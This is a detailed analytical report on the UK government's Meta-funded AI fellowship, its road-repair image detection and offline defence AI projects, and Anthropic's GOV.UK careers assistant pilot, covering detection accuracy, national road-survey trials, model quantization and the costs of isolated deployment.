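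The fellowship fits this programme only in part. Building AI that runs on secured networks for defence teams matches what Kyle had asked for, and placing researchers inside government answers the letter's call for "tangible impact". Ranking road repairs fits less clearly, and Computer Weekly's *Alan Turing Institute fellowship programme boosted by $1m from Meta* described it as closer to Labour's wish to show AI making public services efficient. The simplest explanation is that the Turing and Meta designed the scheme around public services before the institute's priorities narrowed, after which the security work became easier to justify than the rest.

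### Five names

Ian Murray, the minister for digital government, presented the fellows on 27 January 2026. The UK government named five:

- Armin Mustafa of the University of Surrey works on computer vision, the branch of AI that extracts information from images and video.
- Angus Williams is a senior data scientist at the Turing and specialises in practical uses of machine learning in the public sector.
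- Shan Luo of King's College London works on robotics and imaging.
- Frank Soboczenski, an assistant professor at the University of York, studies trustworthy AI and safety-critical systems, in which a failure could injure or kill someone.
- Mingfei Sun, an assistant professor at the University of Manchester, specialises in reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding it for good results.

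The press release introduced these names with the word "including", so there may be other fellows, but none are named in the coverage. *DSIT collaborates with Meta and Anthropic to modernise government services* (Dunton, 2026) lists the same five, and PublicTechnology names four of them. Reuters described the group as a data scientist from the Turing and university researchers, which is consistent with the list. The total is therefore most likely five, although one automated news digest had given it as ten in July.

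Four of the five fellows are university academics, although the government had advertised for the "best AI engineers" and the Alan Turing Institute wanted people who had already released working products. Academics could still fit the call, because the Institute had also invited "exceptional researchers and technologists", and they often write software that other people use. The salary cap and the rule that applicants needed a long-term employer also favoured universities over technology companies.

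A computer vision researcher normally has to show that a method works on a test set, but a council needs software that works with its existing records, passes a security review and still runs after its author has left. Williams has the most obviously relevant experience. The others will depend on i.AI's small permanent team for much of this work.

Williams's selection also put the Turing in an awkward position. It ran the competition and holds Meta's money, and under the scheme's terms it can recover its own employee's salary. There is no sign of favouritism, and excluding the institute's staff would have ruled out some of the country's best-qualified candidates. But publishing the names of the selection panel would have been an easy precaution.

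Luo's case shows how the fellowship year competes with an academic career. In December 2025 a public research council awarded Luo another fellowship, to develop robots with a human-like sense of touch, according to King's College London's *King's robotics and AI specialist helps government upgrade public services* (2026). The university did not explain how Luo would combine the two. Luo said the government fellowship was a chance to apply research to "real civil service challenges" while keeping the work transparent and reproducible. Open code helps make scientific work transparent and reproducible, but those qualities don't guarantee that highways officers will find the tool useful.

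### What survived from the July list

The government did not match fellows to projects in January. It described only the transport models and the offline or secured systems for defence and national security teams, which were meant to help those teams "make vital decisions".

The security project has the clearest link with the July plans, which had put translation of sensitive documents near the top. The January description is broader, covering decision support as well as translation, so it is impossible to tell whether translation remained part of the plan. Decision support is more consequential because the system may also suggest to an analyst what to do about a message.

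The January assignments added transport repairs and dropped the planning tools trained on British law and the offline assistants for paramedics and hospital staff. Nobody explained the changes. i.AI was already building Extract for planning departments, and the government had made it one of the prime minister's showcase projects in August, so a second planning team might have duplicated some of that work. The choice of fellows may also have mattered, since Mustafa and Luo both work with images and neither is known for work on legal text.

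The release mentioned public safety but described no project for it. Murray said the fellows would help with "healthcare, police, transport systems and more". Dunton then listed healthcare and policing as further areas of work, and Reuters reported that the specialists would build tools to improve how authorities "manage public safety". Readers could reasonably have concluded that there was a police project, although the government had announced only an ambition.

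Some coverage also gave the impression that Meta had provided more money. PublicTechnology wrote that DSIT had "announced today" that Meta would supply $1 million, and Computer Weekly reported that the company "is investing" it. This was the same $1 million grant that the UK government had announced in July, through the same institute and for the same 12-month scheme. The confusion is understandable because the January release never used the name "Open-Source AI Fellowship" or mentioned the earlier launch, and it called the fellows a "new cohort", although there had been no previous one.

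The January release quoted Murray, Girolami and Rob Sherman, a deputy chief privacy officer at Meta, instead of Kyle, Innes and Kaplan. In July Kaplan had presented the scheme mainly as evidence for open-source AI. Sherman's statement praised AI experts, advanced AI and better public services but did not mention open source.

### The other partnership: a closed model for job seekers

On the same day, the government announced that Anthropic would help it build an assistant for GOV.UK. The assistant would be optional and would start with jobseekers, giving them career advice and helping them find jobs and training.

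Officials had been preparing this project for almost a year. In March 2025 they published a notice on Find a Tender, the government's procurement website, proposing a pilot on education, apprenticeships and careers for people aged 16 to 34. In August the government used *AI helpers could coach people into careers and help them move home* to ask leading AI companies to lend specialists who would build a prototype in six to twelve months. If the prototype succeeded at every stage, the government could offer it nationally from late 2027.

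The plan was for an AI agent, which carries out a series of steps as well as answering questions. An ordinary chatbot can explain how apprenticeships work, while an agent might ask about a school leaver's grades, search for suitable vacancies, record which ones they liked and help complete the application. An agent can therefore save more effort, but its mistakes can also do more damage. If it gets an entry requirement wrong at the start, every later step may be useless.

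Anthropic said its Claude model would power the assistant and that users would control what it remembered about them. Its engineers would work beside staff at the Government Digital Service so that the government could eventually "independently maintain the system". The government could maintain the code around the model, the instructions given to it, the links to government databases and the tests, but not Claude itself, because civil servants will not have its weights. When Anthropic retires a version, they will have to test the next one or find another supplier.

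In January the government expected the pilot to begin "later this year". By 16 March it was already under way and "concluding soon", according to *Government Departments* (Murray, 2026), a written answer to an MP who had asked about accuracy, user satisfaction and the effect on call centres. Murray gave no results and said an evaluation would follow. Another MP asked whether the government had agreed measurable deliverables with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind under their memorandums. Narayan (2026) replied in *Artificial Intelligence*, referring to the published texts and describing their purpose as "industry cooperation".

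The pilot was over by late November 2026. The UK government's digital roadmap describes, in the past tense, a first trial of an AI assistant that helped people aged 16 to 24 explore careers and apply for jobs, training or apprenticeships. The roadmap does not name Anthropic, but the subject and dates match. The age range had narrowed since the first notice, and the evaluation Murray promised does not appear to be public. The roadmap gives no date for offering the careers assistant nationally. The next step it lists is to add some agent-like abilities to GOV.UK Chat in March 2027.

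GOV.UK Chat also uses Claude but is a separate product, so its usage figures are not evidence that the careers assistant worked. It answers questions from official guidance and, unlike the careers assistant, "does not attempt to provide advice", according to the Government Digital Service's *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026). The Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) reports that the team spent 18 months on two public pilots, in which more than 10,000 people asked 26,000 questions. The team then added the chatbot to the GOV.UK app without publicity on 26 March 2026 and launched it officially on 14 May, by which time more than 7,800 people had used it. The app had 563,000 registered users that week, according to Trendall's *AI chatbot fully integrated into GOV.UK app* (2026).

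### Cost, control and speed

Neither partnership cost the government much at first. Meta paid for the fellows, and DSIT's *GOV.UK Agentic AI Companion* (2025), the tender for the careers assistant, estimated the contract's value at £0. The contract was to run for a year from October 2025, with a possible extension to April 2027. The winning company would be unpaid, but paid contracts for related services would probably follow, according to *GOV.UK Agentic AI Companion Procurement* (2025), a notice from techUK, the technology industry's trade association. Both Anthropic and Meta could hope for publicity. Anthropic could also hope for experience and an advantage if the government later bought a full service. Meta could hope for more users of Llama, but it had no comparable service to sell to the departments hosting the fellows.

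Later costs depend on how many people use each tool. In the earlier example, an open model became cheaper only above 50 million queries a year. GOV.UK Chat handled about 15,000 questions in its first seven weeks, or roughly 110,000 a year at that rate, so paying a closed provider for each use would be far cheaper. But techUK's notice described a planned companion for more than 15 million people. If each asked four questions a year, the total would reach 60 million, and an open model might save money if it worked as well. The government has chosen a closed model for the service most likely to reach that volume, and open models for specialised tools that probably never will. This makes sense if it uses open models for secrecy, but much less if it uses them for the lower cost it advertised in July.

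The August announcement promised that the government would own the careers assistant, just as it will own whatever the fellows add to an open model. The two schemes differ in how much control the government has over the model itself. A department can keep a downloaded model and its data to itself, whereas an outside company decides how long Claude remains available, on what terms and at what price. That risk is tolerable for a 19-year-old looking for an apprenticeship, if the data protection is sound, but it may be disqualifying for a military analyst with secret documents.

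The government can use a closed model without being tied to one company. PublicTechnology reports that GOV.UK Chat originally ran on OpenAI's technology and later moved to Claude. Its developers could change supplier because they had kept their own application and guidance separate from the model. The fellows would need to do the same to be able to replace Llama.

Anthropic's project was clearly faster, with a pilot under way about seven months after the tender. The fellowship took more than six months from its launch to present its fellows, who then had a year to develop their tools. Anthropic supplied a finished model and its own engineers to a team that already had an app, while the fellows had to join a new organisation, learn what its users needed and build something for them, in some cases on secured systems that are slow to work with. A quick pilot also needs much more work to become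 a dependable service, and eight months after Murray called this one nearly finished, there was still no national version.

Both schemes promised to leave skills in government. In *UK Government brings further AI capability into public services* (2026), Kir Nuthi, who leads techUK's work on AI, asked whether government could "retain capability once short-term programmes conclude". The careers assistant has an advantage here because the Government Digital Service (GDS), which is meant to become its permanent owner, took part from the start. Each of the fellows' tools will need a team willing to adopt it, and official policy has since become less favourable to small projects. In June 2026 GDS announced a shift from many standalone pilots to a few large programmes run with departments.

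## The transport project: ranking road and infrastructure repairs from images

In January the UK government described the transport project in a single sentence, as using images and videos to prioritise infrastructure repairs. King's College London repeated the aim a week later without adding detail. Neither named a council, a source of images or a measure of success. "Infrastructure" could mean bridges, drains or street signs as well as roads.

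Roads are the most likely subject, because councils already buy image-based systems for them. The government has not said which design the fellows would use, but most existing road systems work similarly.

### From a camera to a repair list

A camera films the road while the vehicle carrying it does its normal work. In Surrey, a county south-west of London, devices on inspectors' vehicles analyse the video and send the results and anonymised images over the mobile network. Amanda Richards, who manages the county's highways, described the system in slides for the Future Highways Research Group's *FHRG Waypoint Meeting* (2025).

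Software called a detector examines each frame. Engineers train it on thousands of photographs in which people have drawn boxes around the damage. It then draws boxes on new images and gives each box a confidence score. The council or its supplier sets the minimum score that counts as an alarm.

Satellite positioning supplies the location. A vehicle moving at 30 miles an hour and filming ten frames a second covers about 1.3 metres between frames, so one pothole can appear in several of them. The software has to merge these sightings into one record and match that record to the same pothole on the next drive. Otherwise the council would count one pothole many times and could not tell a failed repair from a new defect.

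Measuring the hole is harder, because its size in pixels depends on its distance from the camera. Surrey's devices work out the camera's position relative to the road on each drive, convert the picture into a view from above and measure the defect in that view. *Robust Video-Based Pothole Detection and Area Estimation for Intelligent Vehicles* (2025) combines estimates from successive frames, so one poor image affects the result less.

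Depth is particularly important in Britain, where 73% of highway departments responding to the Asphalt Industry Alliance's *ALARM Survey 2026* (2026) used a guideline depth of 40 millimetres to define a pothole. *Pothole Risk Assessment with Geometrically Grounded Vision Language Models* (2026) presents a system that scores risk from a pothole's depth, size and position in the image. Its measurements have no physical scale, so a council could use it to compare two potholes in similar pictures but not to tell whether either was 40 millimetres deep.

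The last step is to rank the repairs, and a simple method divides the harm each would prevent by its cost. As an invented example, suppose filling a pothole for £90 prevents an expected £180 of damage, while sealing a cracked stretch for £2,000 prevents an expected £10,000 of later resurfacing. Sealing prevents £5 of harm per pound spent and filling the pothole £2, so sealing would come first. But councils have a legal duty to keep roads safe, so a usable system would set aside dangerous defects for urgent repair and rank only the rest this way.

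### Why most alarms can be false

Precision is the share of a system's alarms that are correct, and recall is the share of real defects that it finds. If serious defects are rare, a system with high recall can still produce mostly false alarms.

In a hypothetical network of 10,000 road segments, 200 have serious defects. A system with 90% recall finds 180 of them and misses 20. If it also flags 5% of the 9,800 sound segments, it raises 490 false alarms. Inspectors then receive 670 alarms, of which 180 are correct, so precision is about 27% even though the system classifies 95% of sound segments correctly.

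Such a system could still save work. Sending a repair crew to every alarm would waste 490 journeys, so someone has to check the images first. An inspector could check all 670 photographs in about 11 hours at a minute each, but one who sees mostly false alarms may start to dismiss real ones. The 20 missed defects are harder to deal with because they trigger no alarm and go unnoticed until a later drive, a human inspection or a complaint.

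If recall stayed the same, cutting the false-alarm rate to 1% would leave 98 false alarms and raise precision to 65%. But recall usually falls, because a stricter threshold also rejects some real defects.

Another option is to require an alarm on two drives. If the errors on each drive were independent, the system would confirm 162 real defects and about 25 false ones, for a precision of 87%. Many errors are not independent, however. A shadow may have moved by the next drive, but a drain cover that looks like a pothole will still be there. Inspectors would need a way to permanently dismiss the drain cover, because a camera on a weekly bin lorry could otherwise report it 52 times a year.

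### Surrey's experience

Surrey began looking for a better way to inspect its roads in 2019. It has 3,347 miles of road, repairs about 50,000 potholes a year and needed 14 safety inspectors. It chose a system from Route Reports and compared its detections with the defects that inspectors logged from the same vehicles. The system and the inspectors each found defects that the other missed.

The developers retrained the system every month, using the defects it had missed. By the end of 2021 it had reached an 85% "match rate" with a human inspector, and Richards said two inspectors on the same route agree about as often. This is encouraging, but Richards's slides give no sample size or formula for the match rate, which is not the same as precision or recall. If the developers trained and tested the system on the same roads, the figure may also overstate how well it would work elsewhere.

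Inspectors had been pulling over to examine defects. The cameras worked better when the vehicle kept moving, and driving without stopping cut route times to a quarter of what they had been. The time saved is easier to verify than the match rate, and it matters for a council with only 14 inspectors.

Surrey County Council's publicity claimed more for the system than its engineers did. In January 2025, *First for Surrey as AI takes to the road to spot potholes* (2025) said the council was the first British authority to abandon manual inspections and "solely use video and AI technology" to log and schedule pothole repairs. Richards's slides from five months later are a better guide to how far Surrey trusted the system. They said it would "begin to take over a proportion of the driven inspections", and more of them as it was shown to work.

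### The national trial

The Department for Transport has since commissioned a much larger test, which Muller, Brittain and colleagues carried out for the research company TRL and reported in *PAS 2161* (2026). PAS 2161 is the government's data standard for road condition, which grades each stretch of road from 1 (no deterioration) to 5 (severe deterioration that may require rebuilding). Since April 2026, councils in England have had to use an approved technology to survey their A, B and C roads, according to *Roads*, a written answer from the roads minister (Lightwood, 2026).

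In spring 2025, 16 suppliers entered 25 technologies, which surveyed routes in Cumberland, Essex and Liverpool. TRL also drove 19 council engineers around the routes and asked them to rate the road as they went. The researchers discarded five of the 24 sets of engineers' ratings as outliers or poor matches with the rest, then used the most common remaining rating for each stretch as the benchmark.

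To pass, a technology had to match the benchmark grade exactly on at least 60% of 100-metre lengths and come within one grade on at least 90%. It also had to produce reasonably consistent results on repeated drives and pass at least two of four further tests. Nine technologies passed, including one from Route Reports. The suppliers' first results had agreed too little, so TRL had given them the engineers' ratings for Essex and the overall distribution of grades, and let them submit again. It excluded Essex from the final scoring.

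These pass marks are a poor test of how well a technology finds the worst roads. The engineers put 99% of the lengths in grades 1 to 3 and only 1% in grades 4 and 5. A system that gave every length a 2 would therefore have come within one grade 99% of the time, although it would have failed the exact-match test. A slightly better system could pass both tests without ever recognising a 4 or 5. If it graded two-thirds of the lengths in each of grades 1 to 3 correctly and was one grade out on the others, it would match about 66% of the benchmark exactly. It would also reach the 40% pass mark for average recall across the five grades, which was an optional test.

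The standard also wasn't designed to find individual potholes. TRL's *PAS2161 FAQs* gives an example in which one 10-metre section is rated 5, but the 100 metres around it are rated 2 because most of the other sections are 2s. That suits national statistics and resurfacing plans, but not decisions about where to send a repair crew next. The Department for Transport's *Road condition monitoring standard* (2025) leaves the content and format of data on specific defects to each council and its supplier.

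TRL organised a second trial for autumn 2026 in Nottinghamshire, Lincolnshire, and Cheshire West and Chester. It tried to choose routes with more badly damaged road, and suppliers had until 6 November to submit their results.

### Night, rain and unfamiliar roads

Surrey's early problems included low winter light and changes in the weather. The council tried five cameras before it found one that worked reliably from sunrise to sunset, and the developers added 10,000 training images from different seasons. *iWatchRoad* (2025) also reports that models trained only on clear daylight images performed poorly in low light or on wet roads. They also tended to classify shadows and utility covers as potholes unless the training set included enough images of them without a pothole label.

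*How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?* (2026) measures how darkness and bad weather affect object detectors built for self-driving cars. Their scores fell by 53–58% at night, and one detector lost about a quarter of its score in rain or snow. These systems detect objects in traffic, not road damage, so the exact figures don't apply here. But darkness probably makes road damage harder to detect too, since a pothole at night is a dark patch on a dark surface.

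Moving a detector to different roads can affect its accuracy as much as a change in weather. *PROBE* (2025) tested a widely used detector that scored 87.7% on one collection of road photographs but 24.2% and 43.1% on two others. These scores are mean average precision, which rises when a system finds more defects with fewer false alarms. The study also adapted a model to new roads using unlabelled photographs of them, which raised the two lower scores to 38.1% and 50.3%, still far below 87.7%.

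Percy Lam and colleagues at Cambridge tried adding estimates of depth, since a hole is lower than the surrounding road but a shadow is not. Lam's doctoral training programme, FIBE2 CDT, reports that this improved the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, by 16% to 81% on unfamiliar roads and in harder conditions. The F1 score in the invented example above would be 41%.

A model that performs well in Surrey may therefore do much worse in Cumbria until someone tests and adapts it there. Freeze–thaw damage is one thing to check, because *Pothole Risk Assessment with Geometrically Grounded Vision Language Models* lists potholes formed in cold climates among its untested cases.

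### Detection or money

Even a perfect detector would not provide the money for repairs. The Asphalt Industry Alliance estimates that bringing local roads in England and Wales up to a reasonable condition would cost £18.62 billion, and highway departments estimate that the work would take 12 years. Last year, those departments had £1.37 billion less than they needed to meet their own targets. The Alliance represents asphalt companies, which would gain from more spending, but its estimates deserve some weight because 79% of the authorities responsible for local roads answered its survey.

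Earlier detection could save some money. Filling a pothole costs £63 on average when planned and £94 when unplanned. The overall average of £78 implies that about half of the 1.9 million repairs last year were unplanned. If better detection had turned all of those into planned work, councils would have saved about £29 million, or 2% of the annual shortfall. Sealing cracks before they become potholes might save more, but that also requires money up front.

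Cambridgeshire shows the same imbalance. *AI could save Cambridgeshire CC from future potholes* (Lepone, 2026) reports that the county council paid £100,000 for a contract to use Route Reports and has a maintenance backlog of £800 million. Officers there still check the footage. The contract cost about as much as filling 1,300 potholes, so free software would help a little, but almost the whole backlog would remain.

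Ellie Chowns, the Green MP for North Herefordshire, wants the government to help councils put AI cameras on bin lorries. Chowns (2026) wrote to the transport secretary on 15 July 2026 that the remaining challenge "appears to be one of implementation rather than innovation". She pointed to Noosa in Australia, where the council said it had found and fixed more than 4,300 defects in the first two months of such a scheme. Noosa evidently had the crews to repair what the cameras found, but an English council with a 12-year backlog might mostly add to its list of repairs.

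The letter also contains the best argument that detection still matters. Some minor roads in Herefordshire may be inspected only once a year, so the council relies on residents to report potholes, and many go unreported until they are much worse. A camera that passed every week would find some of these holes while they were still cheap to fix. Detection is a bottleneck on such roads, but much less so on a busy street, where hundreds of drivers can report the same hole.

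Chowns raised the idea in the Commons the next day, in an exchange that Westminster Brief reproduces. Simon Lightwood, the roads minister, cited £7.3 billion for local road maintenance, a £30 million programme that tests new materials and technologies, and the data standard. He did not say whether the government would fund or coordinate cameras on bin lorries. Neither mentioned the fellowship, although the government had announced its transport project less than six months earlier.

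Ranking defects well matters more when money is short, while finding more of them matters less. The order would matter only for urgent repairs if a council could afford them all. When it can afford only a small fraction, a bad choice uses money that could have prevented a more expensive failure elsewhere.

The national standard deliberately leaves the ranking of repairs to councils. TRL told the engineers in its trial to grade a road's condition without considering traffic, the road's importance or maintenance priorities. A badly worn bus route and an equally worn dead-end lane should therefore receive the same grade. The government mentioned prioritising repairs in January, so the fellows may have had this gap in mind.

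Images alone are not enough to rank repairs, because cameras record the surface and the expensive damage may be in the layers below. *ResiliFlow* (2026), which describes an open model of transport infrastructure, limits the model's categories to visible conditions and says it does not infer hidden structural damage. A useful ranking would also need traffic counts, repair histories, drainage records and local costs, which councils hold in different formats and sometimes don't hold at all.

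### What a free model could add

An open detector would not be new in itself. The code for *PROBE* is public, and *ResiliFlow* presents a small detector for roads, pavements and kerbs. The detector has about 1.3 million weights, compared with 70 billion in Llama 3.3, so a modest device in a vehicle could probably run it. Its average F1 score was 57% on 179 test images, which is a fair start but too low to replace an inspector.

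The results of *WildRoadBench* (2026) give no reason to think the fellows could download a large general-purpose open model and use it to inspect roads reliably. The paper used aerial photographs of road damage to test 25 models that handle both images and text. Closed models led in every category, and the best F1 score for cracks was only 33.3%. Newer models may do better, and a smaller system trained specifically on British roads might beat them all.

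The fellows' main advantage over other open projects is their position in government, which could help them obtain images from many councils. A company that works for 20 councils can already train its model on images from all of them, but a council that changes supplier may lose access to that model. With a shared model, Cumbria's images of frost damage could improve the model Surrey uses, and both could keep using it after changing supplier. Councils could also retrain it for unclassified roads, which make up about 65% of England's road network and fall outside compulsory national reporting.

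Even if the software were free, councils would still have to pay for cameras, data storage, links to their repair systems and someone to fix faults. They would also need an approved survey method to use it for their national returns. The Department for Transport approves the complete method, including quality checks, and approval lasts only while the supplier keeps using the same methods. Someone would have to enter an open model in a trial, take responsibility for it and control later changes. If a council retrained its own copy, the approval could cease to apply.

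It would be easier to build an open ranking tool that worked with defect data from any supplier. Councils could keep their existing cameras, set their own priorities and see why one repair came before another. The developers would first need to agree a common format for defect data with councils and suppliers. The government has so far left the format to individual contracts.

A public set of British test images could be just as valuable. The report on the 2025 trial lists the technologies that passed but not their scores, so a council cannot use it to compare their error rates. The fellows could collect images of dark, wet and rural roads, include plenty of serious defects, and have several engineers label each image. A council could then ask every supplier for its precision and recall on the same images before signing a contract.

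## The defence project: AI models that run without an outside connection

In January the UK government promised AI systems that "run offline or within secured networks" and help defence and national security teams make decisions. King's College London added only that such tools would offer "robust data protection guarantees". No detailed specification appears to be public, so outsiders don't know which model the fellows would use, what machines it would run on or which decisions it would support.

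The UK government's July 2025 examples, secure translation and offline help for emergency and NHS staff, give slightly better clues about the project. An intelligence agency isolates a model to stop secrets from leaking, while a hospital only needs one that works without a connection.

"Offline" and "within secured networks" also describe different systems. An offline laptop serves one person, and someone has to update each machine separately. On a secured network, hundreds of analysts can share a few large servers while engineers maintain a single copy of the model, which makes a much bigger one practical.

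The Alan Turing Institute had asked for expertise in secure systems. The government's short descriptions of the five fellows don't mention it, though Frank Soboczenski's work on safety-critical systems is closely related. Staff who already run classified networks would probably have to do much of the installation.

### Setting up a model on an isolated network

The work starts on an ordinary computer with an internet connection. An engineer picks a model, checks that its licence allows the intended use (some developers restrict military work), and downloads the weights along with a program to run them. Such programs are easy to find. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) lists seven for a model with 816 billion weights, including Apple's MLX, which downloads the weights automatically from the website Hugging Face. That download would fail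 on an isolated network, so the engineer has to collect every file in advance, including the many small software packages the main program needs.

Next the engineer checks the files. A hash function turns each file into a short string of characters, which should match the string the developer published. If anyone has changed even one weight on the way, the strings will differ. The file format also matters because some older formats can hold code that runs when someone opens the file, while newer ones hold only the weights and their labels.

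Staff then carry the files across on an approved disk or send them through a data diode, a link whose hardware lets data travel in only one direction. A 400-gigabyte model takes about an hour to cross a one-gigabit-per-second link. If the model is too large for the machines on the other side, the engineer compresses it, preferably before the transfer.

At this point the model has no information from the agency's documents. Engineers can connect the two through a search program, as in Caddy. On a secret network, the search program also has to check each user's clearance before it passes a document to the model. Retraining the model on the documents would remove that control, because the model might repeat their contents to anyone who asked. Search is therefore safer when users have different clearances.

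The engineers should test the finished system in its compressed form, because a developer's published scores are often for the full-size model. To test translation, they could use messages that human linguists have already translated. They should also ask a document assistant questions that its documents cannot answer, to check whether it reports that the answer is missing or invents one.

After that, every security fix, new model and batch of reports has to go through the same checks and transfer. A careful team keeps the previous version in case the new one is worse.

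### How much memory a model needs

A model's weights, also called parameters, take up *P* × *b* / 8 bytes, where *P* is the number of weights and *b* is the number of bits used to store each one. Developers commonly publish weights at 16 bits (two bytes) each.

| Number of weights | At 16 bits | At 8 bits | At 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 8 GB | 4 GB | 2 GB |
| 30 billion | 60 GB | 30 GB | 15 GB |
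| 816 billion | 1,632 GB | 816 GB | 408 GB |

Meta released Muse Glimmer, a model with 30 billion weights, in August 2026. The model would normally need about 55 gigabytes, but Meta's engineers reduced this to under 20, according to SiliconANGLE's *Meta releases open-source Muse Glimmer model with 30B parameters* (2026). The 55 gigabytes is the table's 60 gigabytes expressed in the slightly larger binary units that computers often use. The reduced total leaves a few gigabytes for everything besides the compressed weights.

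The machine also needs working memory, mostly to store a record of the text the model has already processed. Models split text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. Llama 3.3's record, stored at 16 bits, takes up about a third of a megabyte per token, so a file of 100,000 tokens, or roughly 75,000 English words, needs 33 gigabytes. The model's weights occupy 35 gigabytes at 4 bits, so one such file nearly doubles the memory required. If five analysts load files of that length at once, the records take up far more memory than the weights.

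Muse Spark Open has 816 billion weights but uses only 42 billion of them for any one token. It is a mixture of experts, a type of model in which a small router selects a few blocks of weights for each token. As with Llama 4, the machine still has to keep every weight in memory, because the router's choice changes from token to token and can't be known in advance. A long answer may use most of the blocks. Leaving them on a disk until the router selects them would be very slow. At 4 bits each, 42 billion weights take up 21 gigabytes, so a disk that reads 7 gigabytes a second would need three seconds to fetch them for a single token.

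This design saves time. The Apple desktop computer that Meta recommends can read 1.2 terabytes from memory each second. Each token requires reading 21 gigabytes, so the computer can generate at most about 57 tokens a second. If every token required all 408 gigabytes, the limit would be about three.

Meta says two of these computers, with 512 gigabytes each, can hold the whole model. It fits at 8 bits or fewer per weight, but not at 16. Two desktop machines fit in a locked room, so even a small defence team could run one of the larger open models. A vehicle or laptop would need a model closer in size to Muse Glimmer.

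### What compression costs

This kind of compression, called quantization, rounds the weights to a coarser scale. *The Uneven Impact of Post-Training Quantization in Machine Translation* (Marie and Fujita, 2025) describes a standard method, in which the gap between neighbouring values on the scale is the largest weight divided by 2^(*b* − 1) − 1, where *b* is the number of bits. At 4 bits the divisor is 7, so if the largest weight is 0.7, the gap is 0.1 and a weight of 0.33 becomes 0.3. But a single outlier of 7 would widen the gap to 1 and turn 0.33 into zero. Engineers therefore often divide the weights into small groups, commonly of 128, and give each group its own scale.

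Quantising a model to 8 bits usually reduces its accuracy only slightly. *Towards Green AI* (2026) reports that several 8-bit methods kept accuracy within 2.5% of the original in most tests, while 4-bit results depended heavily on the method and the task.

Small models can become much less accurate when their weights are stored in fewer than 4 bits each. *From Signal Degradation to Computation Collapse* (2026) reports that a Llama model with 8 billion weights scored 63.4% at 16 bits, 61.4% at 4, 49.1% at 3 and 24.2% at 2 on a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. The 2-bit score is about what guessing among four answers would get. On school arithmetic problems, the model scored 56.8%, 51.3%, 10.2% and 1.0% at the same bit levels. Arithmetic probably suffers more because an early mistake in a calculation with several steps makes the later steps wrong too.

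Larger models tolerate rounding better. In *Quantization Inflates Reasoning*, Lian, Krichene and colleagues (2026) tested a model with 30 billion weights on six sets of reasoning problems. It averaged 74.8% at full precision and between 74.1% and 77.3% at 4 bits, depending on the method. Compression is unlikely to have improved the model, because most of the sets had only 100 questions, too few to measure a difference of a point or two. A smaller model, with 4 billion weights, fell from 23 correct answers out of 30 to 15 on a mathematics competition with the crudest 4-bit method, though better methods kept it at 21 or more.

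Lian and colleagues also found that compressed models often write out more reasoning before they answer, with extra steps and repeated checks. At 4 bits, the larger model's reasoning grew by about 4% with the two best methods and 43% with the crudest. At 3 bits, the small model's reasoning nearly quadrupled with two of the methods. Compression should make each token faster to generate, but the longer reasoning can cancel out that gain. On one set of problems, the small model took 292 seconds at 4 bits and 285 seconds uncompressed.

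Devices with little memory need compression most, but the small models that fit on them lose the most quality when compressed. On a paramedic's tablet, storing 4 billion weights at 8 bits each would take 4 gigabytes, compared with 2 gigabytes at 4 bits, and the extra memory is probably worth paying for.

### Translation, summaries and the gap with hosted models

Marie and Fujita tested five open models on translation between English and 55 languages. They used COMET, an automatic score that is good at ranking systems but has no fixed meaning, so an agency cannot use it to judge whether a translation is safe to act on. With each weight stored in 4 bits, the two largest models, which have 32 billion and 70 billion weights, rarely lost more than one COMET point, while the smallest lost up to five.

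The losses fell mainly on languages with little text for models to learn from. With one popular compression method, a Llama model with 8 billion weights lost 0.3 points when translating from French into English, but 7.7 from Bengali and 9.7 from Malayalam. Even the model with 70 billion weights lost 6.2 points from Zulu. A different format, GGUF, generally did less harm, so engineers can avoid some of the loss by choosing the right format. The problem still matters for intelligence work, because an agency presumably most wants machine translation for languages in which it has few linguists, and those may well be the ones that compression damages.

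The results for translation into English may also overstate the models' ability. The test set was designed for translation out of English, so its foreign texts are themselves translations, and Marie and Fujita note that translated text tends to be simpler and more regular. An intercepted chat full of slang, misspellings and code words would be much harder to translate.

Good translation scores don't guarantee good summaries. A linguist can compare a translated sentence with the original, but an analyst who reads a summary instead of an 80-page report won't notice what the model left out. The best test would be a set of reports that the agency's own analysts have already summarised, with a list of the facts every summary should include.

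The loss of quality for an isolated user depends first on the size of the machine. In August 2025 the research group Epoch AI estimated that models running on a single gaming graphics card matched the best models of any kind from 6 to 12 months earlier. It warned that the real gap might be longer, because developers are more likely to tune small models for particular tests. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models of any size were four months behind on average in the first part of 2026.

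Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts open models 4.4 months behind closed ones. The length of tasks that closed models can handle, measured by how long they would take a person, has doubled every 5.5 months, so a 4.4-month lag means that closed models can handle tasks about 1.74 times as long. Mozilla adds that either kind is adequate for tasks under eight hours, which should cover translating a message or searching a file. Open models are further behind in cyber security, where the best one trails by six to seven months, according to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

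For a defence ministry, the developer's nationality may matter as much as the size of the model. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) calculated on 3 December that Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind the best closed models. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind, so a ministry that refused to use Chinese models would start almost six months behind.

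Slow updates add to the delay. Suppose security staff take three months to approve the American model, and the network runs it for six months before replacing it. The model in use would be about a year behind on average (177 days, plus 90 for approval and 90 for half its time in service). Translators could probably accept that, but a team defending a network against attackers with current models might not.

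### What isolation protects against

Running a model without an outside connection keeps both an agency's documents and its questions to the model private. The questions can be just as sensitive, because they reveal what the agency is interested in.

Isolation also stops a supplier from switching the model off. In June 2026 the US Department of Commerce required Anthropic to obtain licences before offering its two most advanced models to foreigners. Anthropic could not separate foreign from American users at short notice, so it disabled the models for everyone, according to the University of Surrey's *Frontier AI access is a growing national security question for the UK* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that the company restored access after about two weeks. The shutdown would not have affected an analyst using downloaded weights.

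Alan Woodward and Andrew Rogoyski, who wrote the white paper the University of Surrey was publicising, recommend running frontier AI locally to protect against this "foreign kill switch". They also caution that open weights offer limited protection. The United States has reportedly considered restricting its own use of Chinese open models, and if its allies had to do the same, the US government would control both their main supply of AI and their fallback. Such a rule could cut off future versions, but a foreign government would find it much harder to disable a copy already stored in Britain.

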